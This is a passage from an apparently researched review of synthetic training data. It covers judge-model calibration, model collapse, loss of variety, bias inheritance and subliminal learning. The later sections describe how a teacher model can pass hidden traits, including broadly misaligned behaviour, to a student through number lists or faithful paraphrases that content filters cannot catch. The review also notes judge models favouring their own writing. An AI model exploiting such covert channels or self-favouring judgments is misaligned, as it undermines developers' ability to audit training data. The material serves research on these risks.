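| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

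The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them, scoring the best models too high and the weakest too low on the rubric. A filter that only picks the better of two answers might still work, but one with a fixed pass mark would accept too much from strong generators and too little from weak ones.

The judge's rankings also agreed with individual experts' rankings more than those rankings agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and single experts, and 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. This is probably because the judge was more consistent than a single expert. Arnal and colleagues call the result an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores, but this is unconvincing because the measure depends only on order, which stretching the scores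 doesn't change. The judge's consistency is useful in a filter, but it also means that any bias in the judge affects the whole dataset in the same direction.

One such bias is self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Arnal and colleagues cite this work as their reason for choosing a judge from outside the six models they were testing. Song and colleagues found that their models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10, though the models may have been lenient towards all answers, not just their own. Self-preference is a particular risk when one model both generates and filters a dataset, because it may rate text highly for matching its own style rather than for its quality. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't address mistakes that both models share.

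Another remedy is to fit the judge to expert opinion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this for news. Staff interview senior practitioners about how they assess particular AI answers, then turn the interviews into written standards. Other experts label examples by these standards, and engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces the labels.

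One of these judges sorts the sources that an AI answer cites into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. On about 150 test items, the agreement between two experts was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.81 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. For political neutrality, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

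Goldfarb and colleagues compared the calibrated source judge with two judges that AI coding agents built without expert help. In identifying bad sources, the calibrated judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. This comparison favours the company's method because the agents had to invent their own criteria and had no expert labels. A fairer test would give an ordinary model only the experts' written standards, which would show whether the labelled examples and the engineering are worth their cost.

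The calibrated judge was also much better at classifying single sources than at rating whole answers. When the researchers combined the source scores into one score per answer, the correlation with the experts' overall scores was only 0.37. However, this was more than double the correlation for either uncalibrated judge.

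## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on model output

Even a good verifier lets some mistakes through, and a model that learns from them may generate the next model's training data. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety that can build up over repeated rounds of this training. It can start without any wrong answers, because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly.

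### How a bell curve shrinks

Suppose the real data are people's heights and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, describe the curve completely. A program takes a sample of *n* heights and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It then draws *n* new heights from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and repeats the process on the new sample.

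The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

(1/*n*) × sum of (height − sample mean)²

On average this is slightly too small, because the sampled heights lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected estimate is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the curve that the heights came from. After *t* rounds, therefore,

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

With 100 heights per round, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. The extremes disappear first, as the following shares of the population show. These shares are calculated with a fixed mean and with variance that shrinks at exactly the expected rate.

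| Distance from the original mean | Real data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 29.3% | 9.8% |
| More than 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.09% |
| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.16% | 0.00007% |

After ten rounds, the share of moderately unusual heights (top row) has fallen by only 8%, while the share of very rare heights (bottom row) has fallen by 40%.

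In practice the mean drifts too, because each sample's mean is slightly off. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. The 37% figure is an average raised by a few runs that keep much more of the variance, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Categories such as surnames disappear more abruptly. A surname that 1% of people have is missing from 37% of samples of 100 people. A model fitted to one of those samples gives the surname a probability of zero, so it can never return. For a surname that 10% of people have, the chance of losing it in any one round is about 0.003%.

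### The experiment that made collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to a wide audience through *Nature*. It distinguishes early collapse, when a model starts to lose rare cases, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variance. It also proves that a normal distribution repeatedly fitted to its own samples still collapses when the variance is estimated by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which makes the estimate correct on average. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance then never falls, but a typical run still loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

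Besides sampling error, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may have biases of its own. To see the combined effect, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on those continuations. In one version of the experiment, they trained later models without any of the original text. In another, they included a random 10% of the original data in every round.

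The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text still learned part of the task but did noticeably worse. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

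*Position*, a critical review of this research by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), examined the error curves in an earlier version of the paper. The error rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is less dramatic than the steady slide into nonsense that the jackrabbit example suggests.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made things worse because it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. In the height example, this would be like drawing new heights mainly from the middle of the curve, so variety would shrink even with an unlimited sample. But every generation got real Wikipedia blocks as prompts, which gave it more contact with human text than a fully closed loop would have.

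### Replacing data or adding to it

In both the height example and the harsher version of the OPT experiment, the old data is thrown away after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the developer keeps it. They used linear regression, as Sheen and Zhou did. The first model learns from *T* real items with *d* features each, and the values to predict include random noise with variance σ². Each model then labels *T* items for the next round, adding noise with the same variance.

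Let *c* be the expected error of the first model, which is σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1). After *r* rounds, the expected error is

- *c* × *r* if each new dataset replaces the last one
- *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*r*²) if the datasets accumulate

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round *r*, the newest data make up only 1/*r* of the training set, so their noise moves the model's weights by 1/*r* as much and adds 1/*r*² as much to the squared error.

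Accumulation also makes the training set bigger, which could be why it helps, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered purely synthetic datasets that grow at the same rate. With these datasets, the error rises much more slowly than with a fixed-size dataset, but it has no upper limit.

| Rounds | Error, data replaced | Error, replaced by a growing synthetic set | Error, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
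| 1 | 1 × *c* | 1 × *c* | 1 × *c* |
| 10 | 10 × *c* | about 2.9 × *c* | 1.55 × *c* |
| 100 | 100 × *c* | about 5.2 × *c* | 1.63 × *c* |

Faster growth can stop the rise, but the rate needed depends on the model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example of a slightly biased estimator, for which the amount of synthetic data must grow faster than the square of the number of rounds.

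In the last column, the model after 100 rounds has trained on 100 times as much data as the first model, but its error is 63% higher. The synthetic data can only do harm in this set-up, because nothing selects better outputs or brings in new facts. Keeping the real data limits that harm.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model predicted the original stories less well when generated stories replaced the old ones, but performance stayed the same or improved when generated stories were added to the old ones. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, and such simple text presumably has fewer rare cases to lose than web text.

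With accumulated data, an image model that generated faces kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Average scores may hide this kind of loss. The model's error also kept rising slowly, unlike that of the language models.

### One name for several kinds of damage

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for the models it studies, training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally still causes collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem unless it removes nearly all of their influence. Collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

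This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found no collapse even as the synthetic share approached 100%. A simple example shows how both can be right. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from a dataset in which 1% of the items are synthetic, and the synthetic values are one standard deviation too high. More data of the same kind reduces the random error but leaves the estimate 0.01 standard deviations too high. The squared error therefore never falls below 0.0001 of the variance, which real data alone would reach with 10,000 items. The damage is permanent, but it is bounded and quite small.

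Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They class *Strong Model Collapse* under both a catastrophic rise in error and any rise at all. The results above use the word as follows:

| Result | What counts as collapse | Does it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Height example | Variance shrinks to zero | Yes |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare cases vanish, then the output stops resembling the original | Yes, but mildly with 10% real data |
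| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit | Only if data are replaced |
| *Strong Model Collapse* | Error is higher than with real data alone | Yes, unless the synthetic share vanishes |

Researchers have even interpreted the same graph differently. In a 2023 experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it described the rise as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

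Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions. Developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and their datasets have been getting larger and better filtered. The review forecasts that average performance will not fall catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare material, and it leaves open how much. (Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo are authors of both this review and the accumulation paper, so the two are not independent.)

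The forecast about average performance is well supported, but one argument for it is weak. For categories like the surnames above, the expected number of rounds until only one is left grows in proportion to the sample size. Since there are perhaps a quadrillion tokens of public text, the review calculates that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That is true of total collapse, but rare cases can disappear far sooner. If each sample replaces the last, an item that appears once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next one, however large the dataset is.

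Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the share of real data in an accumulating dataset approaches zero. They also construct models that violate some of these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even though the training set keeps all the original data. It is unclear which case is closer to a large neural network.

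### What one outside data point can do

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of a paper published in *Physical Review Letters*, studies exponential families, a large class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026) announced that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases", but the paper's claims are more cautious.

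If such a model learns by maximum likelihood only from its own output, the averages that determine its parameters follow a random walk. The model eventually reaches a state with no variety left and can't recover, just as a gambler with limited money who keeps playing a fair game eventually goes broke.

One outside data point in every round can prevent this, even if the number of synthetic points is enormous. A larger synthetic sample reduces the outside point's influence, but it reduces the random error in each round by the same proportion.

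Preventing collapse is a low bar, though. In the height example, it is possible to calculate where the loop settles in the long run if some of the 100 heights in every round are new real ones:

| Real heights among the 100 | Expected variance, relative to the original | Typical error of the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.10 |

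One real height per round keeps the curve from shrinking to a point but leaves it narrow and badly off-centre. Ten per round preserve nearly all of the variance, which fits the mild damage in the OPT experiment with 10% real data. In this example, accuracy requires plenty of real data.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can also stop the collapse, but whether it does depends on the model. When they applied one common prior to a model of counts, the model still ended up predicting only zeros, whereas outside data prevented this. They acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than this theory assumes and work in a very different regime.

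### Changing the training instead of the data

Another 2026 study tries to slow collapse by changing what the model learns from each token. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports that the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's method and main result match those in the preprint *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

Ordinary training penalises a model more when it gave the correct token a lower probability. The new method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores tokens to which the model already gave a probability above a threshold, set at 0.9 in the main experiments. Models give especially high probabilities to text they generated themselves, so this reduces the influence of their own output. In a simulation with a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but 0.80 could make the variance grow out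 of control.

The researchers tested Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a fresh batch of human text. This is harsher than ordinary accumulation, which keeps the old human text. They counted a model as failed when it answered fewer than 75% of questions about the first batch correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Models failed between the first and second rewrites with ordinary training, and after three rewrites with the new method. According to the abstract, the new method tolerates 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but the conclusion gives the figure as 1.7 times.

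The broader tests are less impressive. These are the Llama model's average scores when it trained on Wikipedia articles:

| | Human text only | After five rounds of synthetic data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 points |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 points |

Truncated cross-entropy performed better from the start but did not slow the decline. On a second, more varied dataset, it slowed the decline slightly, with a loss of 5.1 points instead of 5.8. It may therefore be a useful training method, but only partly because it reduces collapse. Focal loss, a related method, gives less weight to confident predictions without ignoring them. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that focal loss left a self-trained model underconfident, though adjusting a single setting largely corrected this.

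### Strong skills improve while weak ones fade

In post-training, collapse may affect some skills and not others. A model that writes its own exercises tends to write about what it already knows. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its skills from its answers to school maths problems. The model got better at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and worse at some of its weaker skills, including algebra and scheduling.

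The KITE method has the model write exercises aimed at its weak skills. To get more varied questions, it raises the chance of lower-ranked tokens. It then selects questions for which the model gives several different but plausible answers, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor far too hard. A stronger outside model checks the answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the checked data so far.

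A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 71.1% on four reasoning tests before this training and 72.9% after it. It averaged 71.9% after training on human data and 71.5% with an older method called Self-Instruct. Luo and colleagues define collapse as falling performance on held-out tests, and by that definition the model's average did not collapse under any method in this comparison, including the simplest. The result is therefore better evidence that targeted exercises help than that they prevent collapse. The outside checker and the accumulated data also remove two of the main conditions for collapse.

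Code models can also degrade when trained recursively on their own output, according to earlier research cited in *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026). The Python experiment by Pu and colleagues showed that the outcome depends heavily on whether a filter removes programs that fail to run or give inconsistent results.

### AI text on the web and how to detect it

A developer who never generates synthetic data can still collect it from the web. Schaeffer and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in February 2024 that the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any of the training runs described earlier used. But the figure is a poor guide to the share of web pages written by AI, because much of this output goes into private conversations and the figure is nearly three years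 old.

To judge how dangerous model-written text is, a developer who knew its exact share would still need to know how much of it passes the filters and whether it is narrower or less accurate than the human pages it replaces.

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to screen a collection of text before training, without knowing which model might have written it. It measures three things:

- the variety of the vocabulary
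- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is, since they tend to agree more about machine-written text

SynthSentry then compares these measurements with those from human text written before AI text was widespread. If *f* is the list of three measurements, *μ* their average in the human text and Σ their covariance (how much they normally vary, separately and together), the score is

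√((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

A high score means the collection differs from human text by more than normal variation would explain. Measuring a whole collection averages out many of the errors a detector makes on single documents.

In small English-language tests, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from model families the researchers had held out. Legal, clinical and computer texts are naturally repetitive, so each field needs its own threshold. The first, simpler method of setting thresholds produced four times as many false alarms as intended. The generators were small, and text from the best current models may be considerably harder to detect.

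The tests did not show that removing the synthetic text is worthwhile. Models fine-tuned on contaminated collections were no less accurate, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. These collections contained only one generation of model output, or text that the researchers had written to imitate it, so the tests provide little evidence about repeated training.

### Why rephrasing human pages is different

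The worst results come from a closed chain, in which each model learns only from the one before. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. Across a wide range of settings, a model collapses if and only if unstable data reach it, directly or through other models. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources.

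The large rephrasing projects mostly avoid a closed chain, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. When DatologyAI rewrote web pages for Trinity Large, the source pages supplied the content, so the generator did not have to recall rare facts or produce them by chance. The next project can return to the original pages instead of rewriting the rewrites. Developers also usually mix the rewritten pages with a large amount of web text. Verification can add information the generator lacks.

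The permanent error described in *Strong Model Collapse* could still apply, because rewritten pages differ systematically from the originals. But that error measures how poorly a model fits the real data, and developers rewrite pages because they want something other than a faithful imitation of the web. Whether a worse fit counts as damage depends on what the model is for. Hao and colleagues' models, for example, became worse at predicting ordinary text while their benchmark scores rose.

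These pipelines are also less separate than they look. Many developers use the same few generators, which were trained on synthetic data, and newer web crawls contain more AI text that a pipeline may treat as human-written. Filters can make the problem worse if they repeatedly select the same kinds of page. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* cites research by Qiao and colleagues showing that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased. A classifier that gives higher scores to textbook-like prose could remove unusual dialects or obscure subjects in every round, even if each page it keeps is accurate and written by a person.

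## Bias, lost variety and hidden traits in generated data

A synthetic dataset can teach a student model the wrong things even if every answer in it is correct. It may cover too few kinds of content, repeat the generator's social stereotypes, or carry traits of the generator that no reader can see in the text. A verifier that checks one item at a time will usually miss these problems, because each item may be acceptable by itself and the fault lies in the pattern across thousands of them.

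### Why one model keeps writing similar text

A language model draws each answer from a probability distribution, and generating more answers doesn't change that distribution. If a model compares time to a river in 80% of its metaphors, it will do so in about 800,000 of a million metaphors. Varying the prompts helps less than one might expect, because most prompts leave many details open, such as a character's name or the setting of a maths problem, and the model tends to fill them in with the same few options.

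Post-training seems to make this worse. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time" that varied much less in meaning than those from base models, and larger tuned models generally varied less than smaller ones. One likely cause is that human raters prefer familiar text to novel text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. Training on their preferences makes typical answers even more likely.

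In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the sameness of models' answers on a large scale. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts that say nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

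When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. With min-p, a sampling method that its developers designed to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

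Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the critical review of model collapse.) Jiang and colleagues compared their numbers only with pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

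Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. The shared question doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is also worded more cautiously, and describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

Neither team has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. This matters for the claim that AI is narrower than human writing, since people have also compared time to a river for millennia. It matters less to a developer who wants varied training data. In the new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 604 used the river, which is too many whatever people would have written. (Time was one of the least varied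 of the twelve topics they tried.)

### What the measures of variety miss

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio: different words divided by total words | Range of vocabulary | Old ideas in new words; it also falls as texts get longer |
| Self-BLEU: overlap of word sequences between outputs | Repeated phrasing | Paraphrases of one idea |
| Average embedding similarity | Closeness in meaning and style | Whether the set has one main idea or many |
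| Effective rank: how many independent directions the embeddings spread over | Breadth of the differences | Whether the texts differ in ideas or only in wording |
| Effective number of ideas | How many ideas there are and how evenly they occur | Anything the labeller groups wrongly |

The last measure starts with a person or a model labelling the idea in each text. If *pᵢ* is the share of texts with idea *i*, then

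effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Ten equally common ideas give a score of 10. One idea with an 80% share and four with 5% each give about 2.2, close to the score of 2 for two equally common ideas, so the share of the most common idea is worth reporting as well.

A higher score is not always better, because random text would do well on most of these measures. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small Qwen model continue the openings of human-written biographies. At a high sampling temperature, the model's vocabulary was more varied than the human writers', but the content moved further from what people had written. A moderate temperature gave the closest match.

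### Ways to get more variety

The most direct remedy is to take the choices away from the model. In SYNTH, for example, each question's settings were drawn at random. If a program picks one of 20 settings with equal probability, each will appear in about 5% of the texts, regardless of the model's bias. But someone has to write the list, and the model still makes any choice the list doesn't cover.

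Personas are a looser kind of constraint. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The average effective rank of a single model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labeller also left many more answers unclassified. The prompt clearly changed the wording, but it is less clear how many new ideas it produced.

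Other tests of personas give mixed results. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which used simulated harmful comments to test safety filters, reports that personas made the comments' vocabulary and phrasing more varied with every generator it tried. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), personas made creative writing more varied only with larger models, and detailed personas did little more than simple ones. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes programs that create sets of personas to cover as many traits and opinions as possible, instead of imitating particular people. These sets also matched real human traits better than sets that other methods built to mirror population statistics.

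Using several generators helps somewhat. Under the plain prompt, the pooled answers of all 15 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test had an effective rank of 43.7, compared with 17.4 for the average single model. Part of that increase comes from having 15 times as many answers, and the river still dominated the pooled answers. In another method, verbalized sampling, a model lists several answers with their probabilities, and a program picks from the list.

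Varied source material probably increases variety more than any of these, because it supplies content that the generator would not have produced on its own. For example, in the self-play research described earlier, prompts based on 175 human-written tasks more than doubled the number of distinct kinds of task.

Filtering can undo these gains. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. Filtering a varied dataset with such a judge could leave only the answers that suit one taste, and a judge that prefers its own outputs would make this worse.

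### From the generator's stereotypes to the student's

Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether repeated training on synthetic text strengthens stereotypes about gender and work. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. The model then kept the first 30 tokens of each biography and generated the rest. They continued training the model on the generated biographies and repeated the process for five rounds.

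To measure bias, the researchers gave the model new human biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men and squared the difference. They then averaged the squares across occupations. A higher average means the model treats men and women less equally.

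| Training so far | Gender gap | Accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on biographies | 10.3 | 83.4% | 44.4% |
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 15.4 | 79.7% | 39.5% |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 35.5% |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% |
| Synthetic, round 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before language quality visibly declines. Round 1 fits this well, since the gap widened while the other two scores hardly changed. After that, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell quickly. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so it could not have revealed a decline.

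The human biographies had widened the gap by about as much as the first synthetic round did. When the model wrote new biographies from three human examples instead of continuing real ones, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round 2 and fell back to 13.5 by round 5. By then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so it may simply have become equally bad at judging men and women. The study is decent evidence that a stereotype can grow, but not that it grows steadily.

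Synthetic data can shift bias in opposite directions in different models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed human biographies with synthetic ones that made up between 0% and 50% of the training set. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the mixtures became better at recognising men's occupations and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men. GPT-4o-mini, trained on 89,600 biographies of which half were synthetic, raised its recommended salaries for women and lowered them for men. Li and colleagues suggest that its earlier training in fairness may be the reason.

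The researchers tried three remedies: putting a warning before the synthetic text, masking words that identify a group, and penalising differences between synthetic and real text during training. Each helped in some settings, but none helped in all of them. Using a fair teacher model doesn't guarantee a fair student either. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), student models often relied on misleading correlations more than their teachers did, even after researchers had debiased the teachers.

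An audit for social bias usually compares the synthetic text with its source. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates pretraining text in Indian languages, scores how strongly particular words are associated with religious, caste and racial groups in both the source documents and the text generated from them. A difference between the scores points to something the generator added.

An auditor can check labels for bias by comparing averages by group. *Cyborg Data* (2025) did this for essays that a teacher model had marked. The more machine-made marks the training set contained, the lower each demographic group scored relative to the original marks. Lower marks for every group could just mean that the marker was strict, so the audit also needs to compare the groups with each other.

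A bias audit should cover the trained student's decisions as well as the dataset, because counting how often each group appears is not enough. When Li and colleagues gave Llama prompts that didn't mention gender, it wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the occupations, including software engineer. Yet training on this set produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations of all the sets they tested.

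### Subliminal learning, step by step

A stereotype at least leaves traces that a reader could find. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment, as later papers describe it, works like this:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
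2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A program deletes every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the right format. This removed 23% to 38% of the data, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, without the owl prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

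*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect also appeared with computer code and worked maths solutions. More worryingly, teacher models that the researchers had trained to behave badly in general passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

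Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small amount δ, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about *J*δ. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the product of that step with δ:

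δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η|*J*δ|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The argument holds only if the teacher and student share their starting weights, because a different model would have a different *J*. It also covers only a single small step, so we can't use it to predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

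The signal in the numbers apparently relies on accidental connections that the teacher and student models share, rather than on a hidden meaning that a reader could decode. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reasoned that random damage to a model's weights should weaken any signal that depends on learned associations, such as the link between the number nine and a cat's nine lives. When they added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

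Those connections are not completely arbitrary, though. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits tended to rise together. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could easily miss the effect.

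### Faithful paraphrases and the failure of content filters

Rephrased text is common training data, unlike number lists, so Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences. They told it in a system prompt that it loved a particular animal, and instructed it to preserve the meaning exactly. A model judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed any paraphrase containing a word connected to the chosen animal. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

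In a second version, the sentences insulted the teacher's preferred animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student chose that animal than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no preference.

| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
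| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the result, because when a neutral teacher paraphrased the insults, its student's preference for dolphins hardly changed. A second model judge re-examined the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%. Gisler and colleagues found only seven paraphrased insults in which the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the criticism.

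Content filters fail here because they check whether each paraphrase has the right meaning, and all of them do. A sentence has many faithful paraphrases, and the teacher's preference slightly changes which one it picks. No single choice is suspicious, and removing individual paraphrases leaves the overall tendency in place.

The experiment covers one small model and one harmless kind of trait, which transferred strongly for only two of five animals. No person checked how faithful the paraphrases were. The experiment's setup is also a harsher test than that of most rephrasing projects, where the generator and the student are different models.

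### Is it an artifact, and does it last?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. The new weights are

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

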